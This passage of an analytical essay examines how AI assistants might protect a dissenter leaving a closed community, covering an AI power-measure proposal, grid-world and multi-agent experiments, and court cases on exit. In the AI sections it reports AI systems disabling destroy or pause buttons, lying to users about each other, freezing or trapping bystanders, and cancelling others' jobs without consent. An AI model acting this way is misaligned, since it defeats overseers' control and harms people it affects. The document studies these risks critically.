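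The next stage combines these chances into Ruth's individual power, I. The AI squares each chance, adds up the squares and takes the logarithm to base 2 to get an answer in bits. Any exponent above 1 would fit the theory, but Heitzig and Potham think 2 is the natural choice. If Ruth is certain to reach whichever of two goals she picks, the squares add up to 2 and she has one bit, as she did with her two doors. If the workshop is certain but nursing is only a 50% chance, the squares add up to 1.25 and she has 0.32 bits. If the elders then cut her chance of nursing to 25%, she has 0.09 bits. Squaring favours reliability, so one certain goal counts as much as four goals with a 50% chance each.

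The third stage combines everybody's individual power into a total, P:

P = −log<sub>2</sub> (sum over all people of 2<sup>−ξI</sup>)

In effect, the AI tries to minimize the sum of everyone's penalties, where each person's penalty is 2<sup>−ξI</sup>. When ξ is 1, the penalty is one divided by the number of goals a person is sure of reaching, so it is 1/2 for someone with two such goals and 1/1,024 for someone with 1,024. Adding a second goal reduces the penalty far more than adding a thousandth, which gives the AI a reason to help people who have few options. A larger ξ strengthens this effect.

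Finally, the AI adds up these results over the future, giving later years less weight. For example, if the assistant stopped teaching a girl science at 12, she would have less power at 18, and the AI would count that future loss now. With a discount of 1% a month, it would give the loss a little under half the weight of the same loss today.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula's form from axioms, conditions they think any good measure should meet. Three of these axioms matter most to someone like Ruth.

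- Individualism: the total depends only on how much power each individual has. The village has no score of its own.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who has how much. If Ruth and an elder swapped places, the total would stay the same.
- Limited trade-off: when two people are equally powerful, there is some loss to one of them that no gain to the other can make up for.

Limited trade-off rules out simply adding up bits, because a big enough gain could then outweigh any loss. Heitzig and Potham also show that a more familiar condition, which favours moving power from stronger people to weaker ones, would lead to the same formula.

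Anonymity would differ substantially from how some researchers think about shared assistants. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a single agent that serves several users, each with an authority level and a weight. If an elder had a weight of 10 and Ruth a weight of 1, such an agent would accept a plan that gave the elder one unit of benefit and took nine from Ruth. A company might have good reasons to rank its users this way, but in Ruth's village the ranking would build the elders' authority into the assistant's calculations.

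Heitzig and Potham measure the power of individuals, but in a footnote they mention an alternative that would also count the collective power of any group to reach collective goals. This alternative would bring back the problem that a community can have more options when its members can't leave.

### How firmly the formula protects a last choice

The formula mainly protects a person who has only one choice left between two outcomes, and Heitzig and Potham prove a result about how far that protection extends. For example, Ruth and k other people might each have one bit, meaning one such choice, and a plan would take Ruth's bit away to give the others more.

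Before the plan, each of the k + 1 people has a penalty of 2<sup>−ξ</sup>, so the total penalty is (k + 1)/2<sup>ξ</sup>. Afterwards, Ruth has zero bits and a penalty of 1. The others' penalties can shrink towards zero but never reach it, so the new total is more than 1 however much they gain. If k is at most 2<sup>ξ</sup> − 1, the old total was 1 or less, so the plan must increase the total penalty.

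When ξ is 1, this guarantee protects Ruth against only one other person. With two others, the penalties total 1.5 at the start. If the plan raises each of the others from two sure goals to eight, the total falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8, or 1.25, so the AI would take away Ruth's last choice.

| Others who start with one bit each | ξ needed to protect one person's last bit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 399 (the rest of Ruth's village) | 8.6 |
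| 9,999 | 13.3 |
| 50 million | 25.6 |

Heitzig and Potham set ξ at 1 in their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). The 2026 paper leaves the number open, which seems wise. With ξ at 1, the work plan that takes 99 adults from two options to four, and Ruth from four to one, would pass under the formula. It fails only when ξ is above about 6.6.

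The table also understates how strong the protection would usually be, because everyone else in it has only two options. People with many options have tiny penalties, so giving them even more can't outweigh much harm to someone else. If Ruth's 399 neighbours had 10 bits each, their penalties would add up to about 0.39 when ξ is 1. Taking her last bit would add 0.5, so no gain to her neighbours could outweigh it.

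The drawback of a high ξ is that the AI gives almost no weight to anyone except the person with the least power. Suppose ξ is 13.3, 9,999 people have eight options each, and one person has four. The AI would reject a plan that doubled the options of all 9,999 if it reduced that one person's options by more than about 5%. Heitzig and Potham accept that such strong aversion to inequality might look extreme, but they defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, an idea from social choice theory.

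### What the formula does to an exit

Protecting Ruth's last remaining choice does not necessarily protect her ability to leave. If the elders bolted the gate but let her choose between the workshop and the kitchen, she would still have two options, which count as one bit of choice.

Most people have far more than two options, so suppose Ruth can be sure of reaching any of 1,024 goals inside the village, which gives her 10 bits. If leaving opened up 7,168 more, she would have 8,192 goals, or 13 bits, and would lose 3 bits if the exit closed. But if whoever set up the AI had listed life outside as a single goal, "Ruth leaves", the exit would take her from 1,024 goals to 1,025, and closing it would lose her 0.0014 bits.

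The same road out of the village could produce either number, depending on who wrote the list of goals and how finely they divided it. Heitzig and Potham note that a list can distort the results if some goals appear in many more variations than others, and that people could manipulate it. They suggest, as one remedy, treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. This would make it harder for the elders to cheat, but the result would still depend on how much detail the AI's model of the world contained. For example, a model built from 20 years of village records might have a thousand categories for furniture and only one for everywhere outside the village.

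The formula also gives leaving no special weight, so other options can replace it. The elders could shut the gate and offer Ruth 7,168 new combinations of wood, varnish and handles. That would return her to 13 bits, but she still couldn't become a nurse. Or they could give new options to somebody else instead. In the 2025 paper, with ξ at 1, taking one option from a person who has many can be offset by giving two more to someone who had the same number. If the exit counts as a single goal, two new colours of varnish for a neighbour would offset its loss.

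Even an exit worth 3 bits can be traded away for gains to others. Closing it raises Ruth's penalty from 1/8,192 to 8/8,192 when ξ is 1. A neighbour who also has 13 bits has a penalty of only 1/8,192 to remove, so it would take at least eight such neighbours to make up for Ruth's loss. With eight, each would need more than 65,536 goals, eight times as many as before. In a village of 400 where all 399 neighbours started at 13 bits, another 147 goals for each of them would be enough, an increase of less than 2%.

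Raising ξ to about 2.9 would block that bargain, but it wouldn't protect Ruth's exit if some of the neighbours had fewer options than she does. Suppose one of them has 512 goals and could have 1,024 if the AI closed Ruth's exit. The formula favours closing it at any ξ of 1 or more. The neighbour arguably has the stronger claim to the AI's help, since she has fewer options than Ruth would have even with her exit closed. But a floor that included exit would require the AI to help the neighbour some other way.

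Ruth would be even worse off under the alternative in the footnote. If the village counted as an actor in its own right, closing the exits might raise it from zero bits to one, because it could then promise a two-year contract. With ξ at 1, that gain would count nearly 600 times as much as Ruth's loss of 3 bits. The footnote covers any group, so Ruth and two friends who wanted to change the fund would also count as an actor, though this would depend on the AI recognising them as a group.

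The formula also counts an elder's ability to get Ruth to stay or leave, whichever he wants, as part of his power. Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate how far people can influence one another's power. That question may be reasonable to postpone for most uses of an AI, but it is the main issue between Ruth and the elders.

### Turning the score into decisions

The AI in this proposal chooses better-scoring actions more often, rather than always choosing the best one, and a setting called β determines how much more often. Heitzig and Potham designed it this way because their measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, and an AI that single-mindedly pursued the measure could do great damage to those aspects.

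However, this caution weakens the protection for one person in a large group. If everyone in the village has 13 bits and the AI permanently closes Ruth's exit without helping anybody, the total falls by only 0.025 bits, because she is one of 400. In a small simulation for the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham set β at 5. If β is 5, and ξ and the formula's other exponents for combining results over time are 1, an AI choosing between closing the exit and leaving it open would close it about 48% of the time. Reducing that to 1% would require a β of about 265.

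A designer could use a hard limit instead. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI might pursue some other aim provided that long-term human power never falls, or never drops below its starting level. They warn that such a constraint "might however lead to an infeasible problem". A flood that washed away the only road could reduce everyone's power whatever the AI did, leaving it with no permitted action. Their limit would also apply to total power, so Ruth could lose her exit if others gained enough. A limit for each person would protect her better, but it would be even easier to break by accident. If two members each had a guaranteed right to leave today and the last bus had one free seat, the AI couldn't keep both guarantees.

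Some of the behaviour Heitzig and Potham expect would be good for Ruth. Their AI would tend to make binding promises, because people can reach more of their goals when they know how it will respond. It might promise to release any member's school record on request. It would sometimes ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, but it would eventually obey. In one example, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and the AI asks once before acting. Asking once seems about right for an assistant about to send Ruth's college application.

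More worryingly, the assistant would also limit people's choices to avoid overwhelming them. The number of options it offers depends on its estimate of how well a person can pick the right one. If it estimates that Ruth is 20 times as likely to choose the option she wants as any particular wrong one, the best menu in the model has 19 options. If it estimates that she is only three times as likely, the best menu has two. An assistant that learned from the elders' records that girls make poor decisions could therefore give girls fewer choices and count this as empowering them.

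Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the AI could also give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would leave them with less power. The 2025 paper gives a worked example that fits a vote on the common fund. Ruth and her neighbour Esther each have a proposal, and each can either help the other or push only her own.

| What they do | Chance that Ruth's proposal passes | Chance that Esther's proposal passes |
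|---|---|---|
| Both help | 75% | 75% |
| Only Esther helps | 100% | 33% |
| Only Ruth helps | 33% | 100% |
| Neither helps | 17% | 17% |

If Ruth expects Esther to help, she does best by pushing only her own proposal. If she expects Esther to be selfish, she does best by helping, which gives her a 33% chance instead of 17%. The AI therefore tells each woman that the other will be selfish. Both help, and each has a 75% chance. The formula rates this above any outcome in which they have accurate beliefs and respond sensibly to them.

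Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's total power. They suggest penalising the AI for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the AI itself expects them to do. That penalty seems essential for a dissenter. Whether Ruth speaks up depends largely on how many neighbours she thinks agree with her, and an AI willing to lie about this could keep the village quiet because it expected a quarrel to leave everyone with fewer options.

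An assistant that protects Ruth's right to leave the village could still prevent the village from getting rid of it. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis of a single person with a pause button and a destroy button, the AI usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying the AI would permanently end its help. It may also disable the pause button if people rely heavily on the AI and are likely to press the button. In one calculation, pausing cuts a person's power from 100 bits to 90, and the AI keeps the button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in 11.

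### A door, a key and a second person

Heitzig and Potham have published only one simulation of their approach, in the 2025 paper. It contained a robot, one person and a locked door that the person couldn't open. The robot aimed to increase the person's power and had no information about where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

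This is very close to the help Ruth needs. But the person was alone with the robot, so nobody gained from keeping the door shut, and the part of the formula that balances one person against another had no effect. Heitzig and Potham plan another paper with methods for larger settings.

Yang and colleagues added a second person, a bystander whom the assistant doesn't serve. They generated 400 random five-by-five layouts of their grid world. Each simulated person walked towards a target square, and scored a point and got a new target on reaching it. The assistant's objective was either to increase the user's empowerment without knowing the user's target, or to work out the target and help the user reach it.

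The study measured the bystander's empowerment over three steps. For each possible first move, a program simulated many runs in which everyone moved at random for the next two steps, and recorded where the bystander ended up. The more the first move affected the final position, the more empowerment the bystander had. The study counted a layout as harmful if a random assistant left the bystander with more empowerment than the assistant being tested did.

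There were 100 layouts for each level of ability, and the table gives the percentage in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant could do | Increase the user's empowerment | Help with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

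The standard errors are 5 percentage points or less, so the small differences in the first two rows could easily be chance, but the large ones in the last two rows almost certainly aren't. Both objectives were tested on the same layouts, so the large differences came from the objective. More ability didn't always mean more harm to the bystander, because the most capable version did the least harm when the assistant aimed at empowerment.

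Yang and colleagues suggest that the extreme figure of 96% arises because an assistant that has worked out where the user is going may treat the bystander's movements as interference, which it can remove by freezing the bystander for three steps at a time. The empowerment version already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain from a freeze. If this is right, an assistant devoted to the elders' particular plans for the fund might be harder on Ruth than one that gave the elders more options.

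In one of the layouts with the greatest harm, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's target for the rest of the run, while the bystander kept trying to reach it. In another, the assistant moved boxes to create a narrow gap and then stood in it.

In the case most like Ruth's, a bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box at any time, but it learned not to, because the user's target never appeared in that corner and freeing the bystander never helped the user. The assistant hadn't built the trap and gained nothing from it. Likewise, an assistant that served only the elders could hold Ruth back without being instructed to, by never helping her leave.

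Whether this counts as harm depends on what the assistant is compared with. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander by luck, so one that never frees the bystander scores worse. Compared with an assistant that does nothing, it does not reduce the bystander's power by leaving the box in place. Kukathas could say that it merely declined to help. That defence is weaker when the assistant controls the only way out, as it does in the corner and as the elders' assistant might in a village where it holds the school records.

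Like the assistant in the grid, many present-day assistants are still organised around an individual user, according to *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of the research. Their standard format puts all human input under a single "user" role, and their training often reduces people's feedback to one overall score. If the supplier measures only the elders' satisfaction, Ruth may use the elders' assistant every day and still be a bystander.

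As an obvious remedy, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in a separate trial with 110 layouts. The user-only assistant had harmed the bystander in 106 of these. The joint objective improved the bystander's position in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's score, though the bystander scored more.

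A sum that weights the user and the bystander equally can still sacrifice one for the other. It ranks 4 bits for the user and 1 for the bystander above 2 bits each, because the totals are 5 and 4. Heitzig and Potham's formula with ξ at 1 ranks them the other way, because the penalties total 9/16 for the first option and 1/2 for the second. It would be useful to know whether their formula would have helped in more than 52% of the layouts, and whether the user would have lost more points as a result.

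Protecting Ruth also creates a practical problem, because the elders pay for the assistant and may not buy one that works less well for them.

### What two people in a grid leave out

The percentages from the grid depend partly on the starting positions. The program that generated the layouts hemmed the user in with boxes so that the assistant would have something to do. The percentages also measure only how often the bystander lost influence, not how much.

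More importantly, neither person could leave the grid, so the experiments test whether someone can move around inside it, not whether they can exit. Even with a gate, a measure that looks three steps ahead would have missed it from most squares. Ruth's way out takes years and starts with chemistry lessons that barely change what she can do this week.

The two people also had no relationship. The user couldn't punish the bystander, raise her, pay her or read her questions, and she couldn't persuade the user of anything. With only one bystander, nobody could find an ally or start a protest. She had no parents who might lose their house and no faith that made her want to stay. The grid therefore can't show whether families or neighbours would notice the harm and stop it.

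Researchers can now run such tests in richer settings. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, point out that most earlier work on empowerment used worlds small enough for a program to list every situation in a table. Their method treats empowerment as the number of skills an agent could carry out from where it is. In the survival game Crafter, an agent that tried to increase its own empowerment learned to build a house. Crafter is much more complex than a world of 25 squares, but an agent that collects resources to keep its own options open may not be good for Ruth.

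*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used language models instead of a grid to simulate groups of people. In one set of scenarios, 4, 8 or 16 simulated users shared a food order or a holiday booking, and one of them made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent that served everyone honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents that each served one user.

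This result gives some reason to doubt that a private assistant would be enough to protect Ruth. Her agent would have to deal with everyone else's, and in a related test where agents shared a computing budget, many never acted. As the teams grew from four to 16, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% to 10% for one model and from 82% to 25% for another. But the single agent in these tests was trying to serve all the users and had no elders above it, so the comparison provides little evidence about a shared assistant that answers to the elders. A private assistant could also help Ruth find a college without negotiating with anyone in the village.

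In the budget test, some agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without those users' consent, a small version of overruling a dissenter. The OpenAI and Qwen models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Claude Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times and Claude Opus 5 never did. Paliskara and colleagues regard this as a bad experience for the affected users. But runs with these interventions usually produced more value for the group than runs of the same scenario without them, so training agents only on the group's total value could teach them to intervene this way more often.

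## Court rulings on members who left, were expelled or dissented

A member can still sue if neither the elders nor their AI assistant will help. Judges heard disputes between religious groups and their members long before AI assistants existed, and the rulings show which losses a court can reduce. Ruth's first claim would probably be for her wages.

### Property and fair hearings

The nearest precedents come from the Hutterites, who live in farming colonies and own nothing individually. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), a Manitoba colony had expelled members who left the Hutterite church for the Radio Church of God, and they asked for a share of the colony's assets. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the expulsions and, as Esau recounts in *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes*, ruled that former members had no claim to a share. Most of the judges enforced the Hutterites' rules,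 under which members give the colony all their time, labour and earnings without pay and take none of its property when they leave. Justice Pigeon dissented because he thought freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that a church can't make rules that take this freedom away.

The ruling therefore didn't change what members lose under the colony's rules when they leave. Esau writes that they have only whatever skills they happened to learn there, unless the colony gives them something. Holding members to the rules seems fair for someone who joined at 40 after reading them, but it is harder to defend for someone born in the colony, who, as Green would point out, never joined it the way people join a club.

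In a second Hutterite case, the colony lost. Daniel Hofer Sr. of the Lakeside colony said he had invented a hog feeder, but another colony had patented a similar one. Lakeside told him to stop making his, and he refused. At a meeting, the members punished him by telling him to eat and worship alone. When he refused that too, they said he had expelled himself. They later treated three of his adult sons as expelled for supporting him, told three younger residents to leave, and asked the courts to order all seven off the land.

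In *Lakeside Colony of Hutterian Brethren v. Hofer* (1992), six of the seven judges ruled against the colony, which had expelled Hofer after a quarrel over a feeder. They considered whether the colony had followed its own rules and the principles of natural justice, not whether the quarrel justified expulsion. Natural justice requires that a member know the accusation in advance, have a chance to answer it and face an unbiased tribunal. Hofer had no warning that he might be expelled at the first meeting, and the colony held a second meeting ten days later only to see whether he would repent. Justice McLachlin dissented, saying that Hofer had known exactly what he was risking. The majority required proper notice even though they accepted that it might have changed nothing.

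According to Esau, the Lakeside colony gave the members proper notice and expelled them again, and in 1994 a Manitoba court upheld the expulsions and refused them any share of the assets. A fair hearing is most useful to a member who might persuade the voters. Only baptised men could vote at Lakeside, so a woman in Hofer's position would have had to plead her case to an all-male group of voters.

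Ruth's elders would have to show that her community has a rule like the Hutterites'. If she never agreed to work for nothing, her claim to back pay looks stronger than the Hutterites' claim. But the elders might not need a signed document, because the Supreme Court of Canada held that a well-established custom can count as an unwritten term of membership.

Hutterites who left in large numbers did better. In the 1990s a schism divided the roughly 100 colonies in Manitoba almost evenly, and both factions claimed property. Their leaders eventually agreed, without a court order, to split the assets of the disputed colonies in proportion to the number of members on each side. The settlement fits the bargaining models' prediction that leaders give way to people whose departure would hurt them, since half a colony can do much more damage by fighting than one person can.

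American judges have refused to hear such claims. Church Law & Tax describes a federal court that dismissed a suit by expelled Hutterites because the First Amendment bars civil courts from reopening a church's decisions when that would require extensive inquiry into its doctrine. This keeps judges from ruling on theology, but it also leaves the property with whoever already controls it.

### Schooling that ends early

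In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with three Amish and Mennonite fathers whom a local court had fined $5 each for taking their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school after eighth grade. State law required attendance until 16. The Court accepted that high school would expose Amish teenagers to values at odds with their faith at the age when they were deciding whether to accept it. Wisconsin argued that children who later left the community would be badly prepared. The majority replied that another year or two of school would add little, and that Amish children learned practical skills and work habits that would keep them from becoming a burden on society.

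That is a low standard, because Ruth could support herself by upholstering chairs and still have no chance of becoming a nurse. Justice White agreed with the result, partly because the children would miss so little school. But he also observed, as Morgan (1986) notes in *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*, that many Amish children leave the faith as adults and have to make their way like everyone else.

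Justice Douglas partly dissented because the case concerned the children's future and almost nobody had asked them about it. Only Frieda Yoder had testified that she objected to high school, so Douglas agreed with the ruling for her father but not for the other two fathers. Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* reprints part of the dissent, in which he warned that if a child's education is cut short, "his entire life may be stunted and deformed". Justice Stewart answered that nothing in the record suggested the children disagreed with their parents.

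Stewart's answer is weak, because a court that doesn't ask children what they want will have little evidence that they want anything different from their parents. But children may not feel able to speak freely in court. Frieda was a teenager living at home, and an answer that helped the state would also have helped convict her father. A judge would learn more from a private interview by someone independent than from testimony in open court.

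*Yoder* still influences what religious parents can demand. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that parents in Maryland could withdraw their children from lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters while their lawsuit continued. The majority rejected the idea that *Yoder* was a special exception for the Amish. The same month, New York's highest court upheld state rules under which a private school that doesn't provide an adequate secular education may no longer count as a school under compulsory attendance law. The rulings are compatible, since parents may have a right to remove a child from particular lessons while the state can still require a basic education overall. If courts treated an AI tutor the same way, Ruth's parents might be able to block a lesson on sexuality but not every science lesson.

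Former students can also sue years later, as Yochonon Lowen and his wife, Clara Wasserstein, did in Quebec. They had attended schools run by the ultra-Orthodox Tash community north of Montreal in the 1980s and early 1990s, Global News reported. Lowen testified that when he finished school he had never heard of science and couldn't read or write English or French, according to CKPG Today's *Ex-Hasidic couple lose case against Quebec government over inadequate education* (2020). The couple didn't seek damages but asked the court to declare that the schools were illegal and that Quebec had broken the law by tolerating them, according to TJL, which represented them.

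Justice Castonguay refused in December 2020 because he thought the authorities had already dealt with the problem. Top Class Actions' *Ex-Hasidic Couple Takes Quebec Government to Court Over Inadequate Education* describes a 2017 compromise that let these schools teach religion while children studied the provincial curriculum at home. Later rules required the children to cover the same subjects as other pupils their age and sit provincial exams. According to TJL, the judge criticised Tash leaders for resisting the government's efforts, but he did not find the full-time religious schools illegal.

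The lawsuit may have helped to improve schooling for children still in the community, but it did nothing to ease the difficulties that leaving had caused Lowen. Anyone with his education is likely to reach court late, because he must first leave, find out what he should have been taught, and find a lawyer. By then the school may have changed, and a declaration is of little use to him, but money for adult education could still help.

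### Membership and the right to come back

Some members want to stay, but the group excludes them or their children. The Santa Clara Pueblo denied membership to the children of women who married outside the tribe, including those of Julia Martinez, whose husband was Navajo. According to *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, the excluded children couldn't vote or hold secular office, inherit their mother's house or her interest in communal land, or remain on the reservation after her death.

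Martinez and one of her daughters sued the tribe and its governor. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal judges had no power to decide whether the rule was fair. The Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968 promised tribal members equal protection, but the only federal remedy it expressly provided was for people in detention. Congress also wanted to protect tribal self-government, and the majority thought federal lawsuits over every other complaint would undermine it. Justice White objected that this left Martinez to seek justice from the same authorities she accused of wronging her.

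*Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012) reports that members voted overwhelmingly to change the rule. This supports the view of Benhabib and Deveaux that people who live under a custom can reform it. But a child who was ten at the time of the ruling was 44 by the time of the vote, and she might already have lost the family home when her mother died.

Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman from New Brunswick, lost her Indian status and her place on the reserve under the Indian Act's marriage rule. After her marriage ended, she wanted to return. Canada's Supreme Court had already upheld the rule in another woman's case, so Lovelace complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

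In *Sandra Lovelace v. Canada* (1981), the Committee couldn't judge Lovelace's original loss of status, because she had married before the Covenant bound Canada, but it could judge the continuing effects. It relied on Article 27, which protects the right of people in minorities to enjoy their culture with other members of their group. According to ESCR-Net's summary, the Committee found that Lovelace still belonged to the Maliseet, since she had grown up on the reserve and had been away only during her marriage. It also found that no community outside the reserve shared its language and culture, and that keeping her out was neither reasonable nor necessary to preserve the group's identity.

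No court could enforce those views. The Committee asked what Canada had done about them, and the government replied in its *Response of Canada to the views of the Human Rights Committee* (1983). Parliament didn't change the law until 1985, more than seven years after Lovelace complained. The Mulroney Institute credits her case with the change.

A right to return can make leaving less frightening for someone who has never left before. In the earlier bargaining example, life in the village was worth 4 to Ruth and life outside was worth 7 after the losses from leaving. If she has an even chance of failing, and failure is worth nothing, leaving is worth only 3.5 on average, so she stays. If she could come home after failing and resume her old life, leaving would be worth 5.5, and she would go. The elders could keep her by announcing that nobody who leaves may return, without changing her wages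 or school record.

*Lovelace* would give Ruth limited help against such an announcement. Canada's Parliament had written the rule that kept Lovelace off the reserve, so a body that supervises governments could tell Canada to change it. The Santa Clara Pueblo wrote its own rule, as Ruth's elders would, and outside judges have been much less willing to interfere with rules a community makes for itself.

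### Children after a divorce

Chava Weisberger was 19 when a matchmaker introduced her to her future husband, Naftali. They belonged to a Hasidic community in New York and had three children. They agreed to divorce after she told him she was attracted to women. According to *Weisberger v Weisberger* (2017), a judgment of New York's Appellate Division, she testified that she never spoke to a lawyer about the agreement. She signed it at a religious court after a mediator promised to add missing changes. She gave up maintenance and any division of the couple's property, and promised to raise the children as Hasidic "in all details". Naftali promised $600 a month for all three children and, by her account, paid none of it.

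By 2012 Chava had come out as a lesbian, dressed the children in secular clothes and let them ride a train on the Sabbath. Naftali asked for sole custody, and the trial judge granted it. Chava could have the children unsupervised from Monday to Thursday, but only if she followed Hasidic practice whenever they were with her or she visited their schools. She had already lived under a similar temporary order and testified that it made her feel like a hypocrite.

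The appeal judges returned custody to her in August 2017, nearly five years after Naftali filed his motion. They held that the trial judge had given the religious clause too much weight. Religion may be one factor in a custody decision but can't settle it alone, and a court will enforce such a clause only as far as it serves the children's interests. They also held, as quoted in the New York Appellate Digest, that courts may not compel anyone to adopt a religious way of life. But Naftali kept the final say over the children's education. He could also require them to be fully observant when they were with him or at a school that demanded it.

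Chava could leave the community and still raise her children, but they would continue to attend its schools. This made leaving much easier for her. It did less for the children's chances of leaving later, which would depend on what those schools taught.

Later New York rulings set similar limits. In *Cohen v Cohen*, the father was the parent who had left. According to the New York Appellate Digest (2020), the court could tell him to make sure his children followed Hasidic rules while they were with him, but a later order that he follow the rules himself was unconstitutional. In *Weichman v Weichman* (2021), the judges cancelled an order forbidding a mother to take her child anywhere that violated the rules or traditions of his Hasidic faith. They left him in the yeshiva he had attended since he was two, where he was doing well.

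It makes sense to avoid moving a happy child, but doing so favours the community over a parent who leaves late. A mother who leaves when her son is two may get to choose his school. If it takes her eight years to find the courage or the money, the boy will have friends, a language and a religious education that a judge will hesitate to disturb.

### The right to leave a country

International law gives citizens a clearer right against their state than Ruth has against her elders. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds more than 170 states, guarantees everyone the freedom to leave any country, including their own. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999) explains this right.

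The right covers a week's holiday as well as permanent emigration, whatever the traveller's reasons, and it applies to foreigners too. Since people usually need a passport to travel, a state can violate Article 12 by refusing to issue one. The Committee found that Uruguay did so when it denied a passport to a citizen, Sophie Vidal Martins, without giving a justification.

Governments may limit the right only to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights and freedoms. A law must authorise the limit, which must also be consistent with the Covenant's other rights. The limit must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work and the harm to the traveller is proportionate to the benefit. A state can therefore keep people out of a military zone, but it can't forbid someone to go abroad merely because he knows state secrets. A pending criminal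 case can justify an exit ban for a time, but the Committee found a violation where Peru had kept a man from leaving for seven years with no end in sight.

The law must also use precise criteria and may not give officials unlimited discretion. A government would have trouble meeting that requirement if it stopped people at the airport because a computer gave them a high risk score that nobody could explain.

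The UN Human Rights Committee criticises several obstacles to leaving a country that resemble those members of a closed community might face. Officials charge high fees, delay applications, or punish applicants by having them sacked or their children expelled from school. The Committee also says that states must protect people from private interference, and that a woman's freedom to move must not depend on a relative's decision. If Ruth's father locked up her passport, the state would have a duty to help her get it back.

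Article 12 also forbids governments from arbitrarily depriving people of the right to enter their own country, and the Committee thinks denying anyone that right would rarely, if ever, be reasonable. The treaty doesn't require a village to return Ruth's wages, or any other country to let an emigrant in. That second gap led Sharp to extend his argument from leaving to immigration.

### Losses and disputes that seldom reach a judge

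Judges can order elders to pay a debt, hold a proper hearing or hand over a child, but they have much more trouble remedying shunning. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear the complaint of a Calgary estate agent expelled by his Jehovah's Witness congregation. About half his clients were Jehovah's Witnesses, and he said they had stopped dealing with him. The judges held that he had no legal right to these clients' business, and that even a congregation's rules of procedure may depend on doctrine, which courts aren't competent to interpret.

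Three years later the same court ruled that five people could not sue over their expulsion from a Toronto church, which they had complained was too soft on an allegedly heretical movement. iNFOnews' *Members of Ontario church cannot sue over expulsions from congregation* reports that the five said the church had broken its own procedures. According to Bennett Jones' *Beyond Review*, judges will enforce a voluntary association's rules only if the claim depends on an underlying legal right, such as a property or contract right. The Lakeside members met this test because they stood to lose their homes and livelihoods. Ruth could probably meet it with a claim over her wages, but not with one over her friends' silence. A judge could also do little about a fear of damnation or a worry that the elders will retaliate against her parents.

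Reported cases also give a distorted picture of who needs help, because most people with a grievance never sue. Esau writes that the Lakeside members gave up any claim to the colony's assets because their religion forbade them to bring lawsuits. Other members can't afford a lawyer, don't know they have a claim, or still hope to be welcome at home. People who leave on good terms don't appear in the law reports either. If 60 of 100 people leave amicably, 37 lose their savings but don't sue, and three sue, the reports will contain at most those three. Amicable departures would then look rarer than they are, and nearly everyone who lost their savings would be missing.

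## Studies of divorce, emigration and closed communities

Economists and political scientists use death certificates, censuses and household surveys to study what happens to whole populations when leaving becomes easier or harder. These records include many people who never go to court. Researchers can't randomly choose who is able to leave, so they look for a law, a frost or a financial crash that changed people's ability to leave for reasons unrelated to how their spouses, elders or rulers behaved.

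### Divorce without a spouse's consent

In 1969 California's governor, Ronald Reagan, signed a law creating unilateral divorce, which one spouse can obtain without the other's consent. Many other states followed. Before these reforms, a wife whose husband refused a divorce had to prove in court that he was at fault. She could move out without a divorce, but she couldn't remarry or claim a share of the couple's assets.

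Economists disagreed about whether such a law would help people who stayed married. If the worst outcome of a quarrel is that the couple stay married but stop cooperating, the law gives neither spouse more power. But if each spouse compares the marriage with life after a divorce, the law gives more power to the spouse who more wants to leave, as the models of credible threats predict.

Stevenson and Wolfers (2006), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, tested this with 36 states and the District of Columbia, which introduced unilateral divorce in different years. The other 14 states served as a comparison, because five had no unilateral divorce and nine had introduced it earlier. A national trend, such as more women taking paid jobs, should have affected both groups. If women's lives improved more in the reforming states, and only after the reform, the law is a more likely cause.

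Their clearest result concerns suicide between 1964 and 1996.

| Years after the reform | Change in women's suicide rate | Change in men's suicide rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | −1.4% | +0.5% |
| 7–8 | −6.6% | −1.3% |
| 13–14 | −11.1% | −3.6% |
| 19 or more | −16.4% | −4.3% |

Over 20 years, the suicide rate among women was 8.3% lower on average. The usual rate was 54 suicides per million women a year, so a state with two million women would have had about nine fewer deaths a year. The changes for men, taken together, could easily be due to chance.

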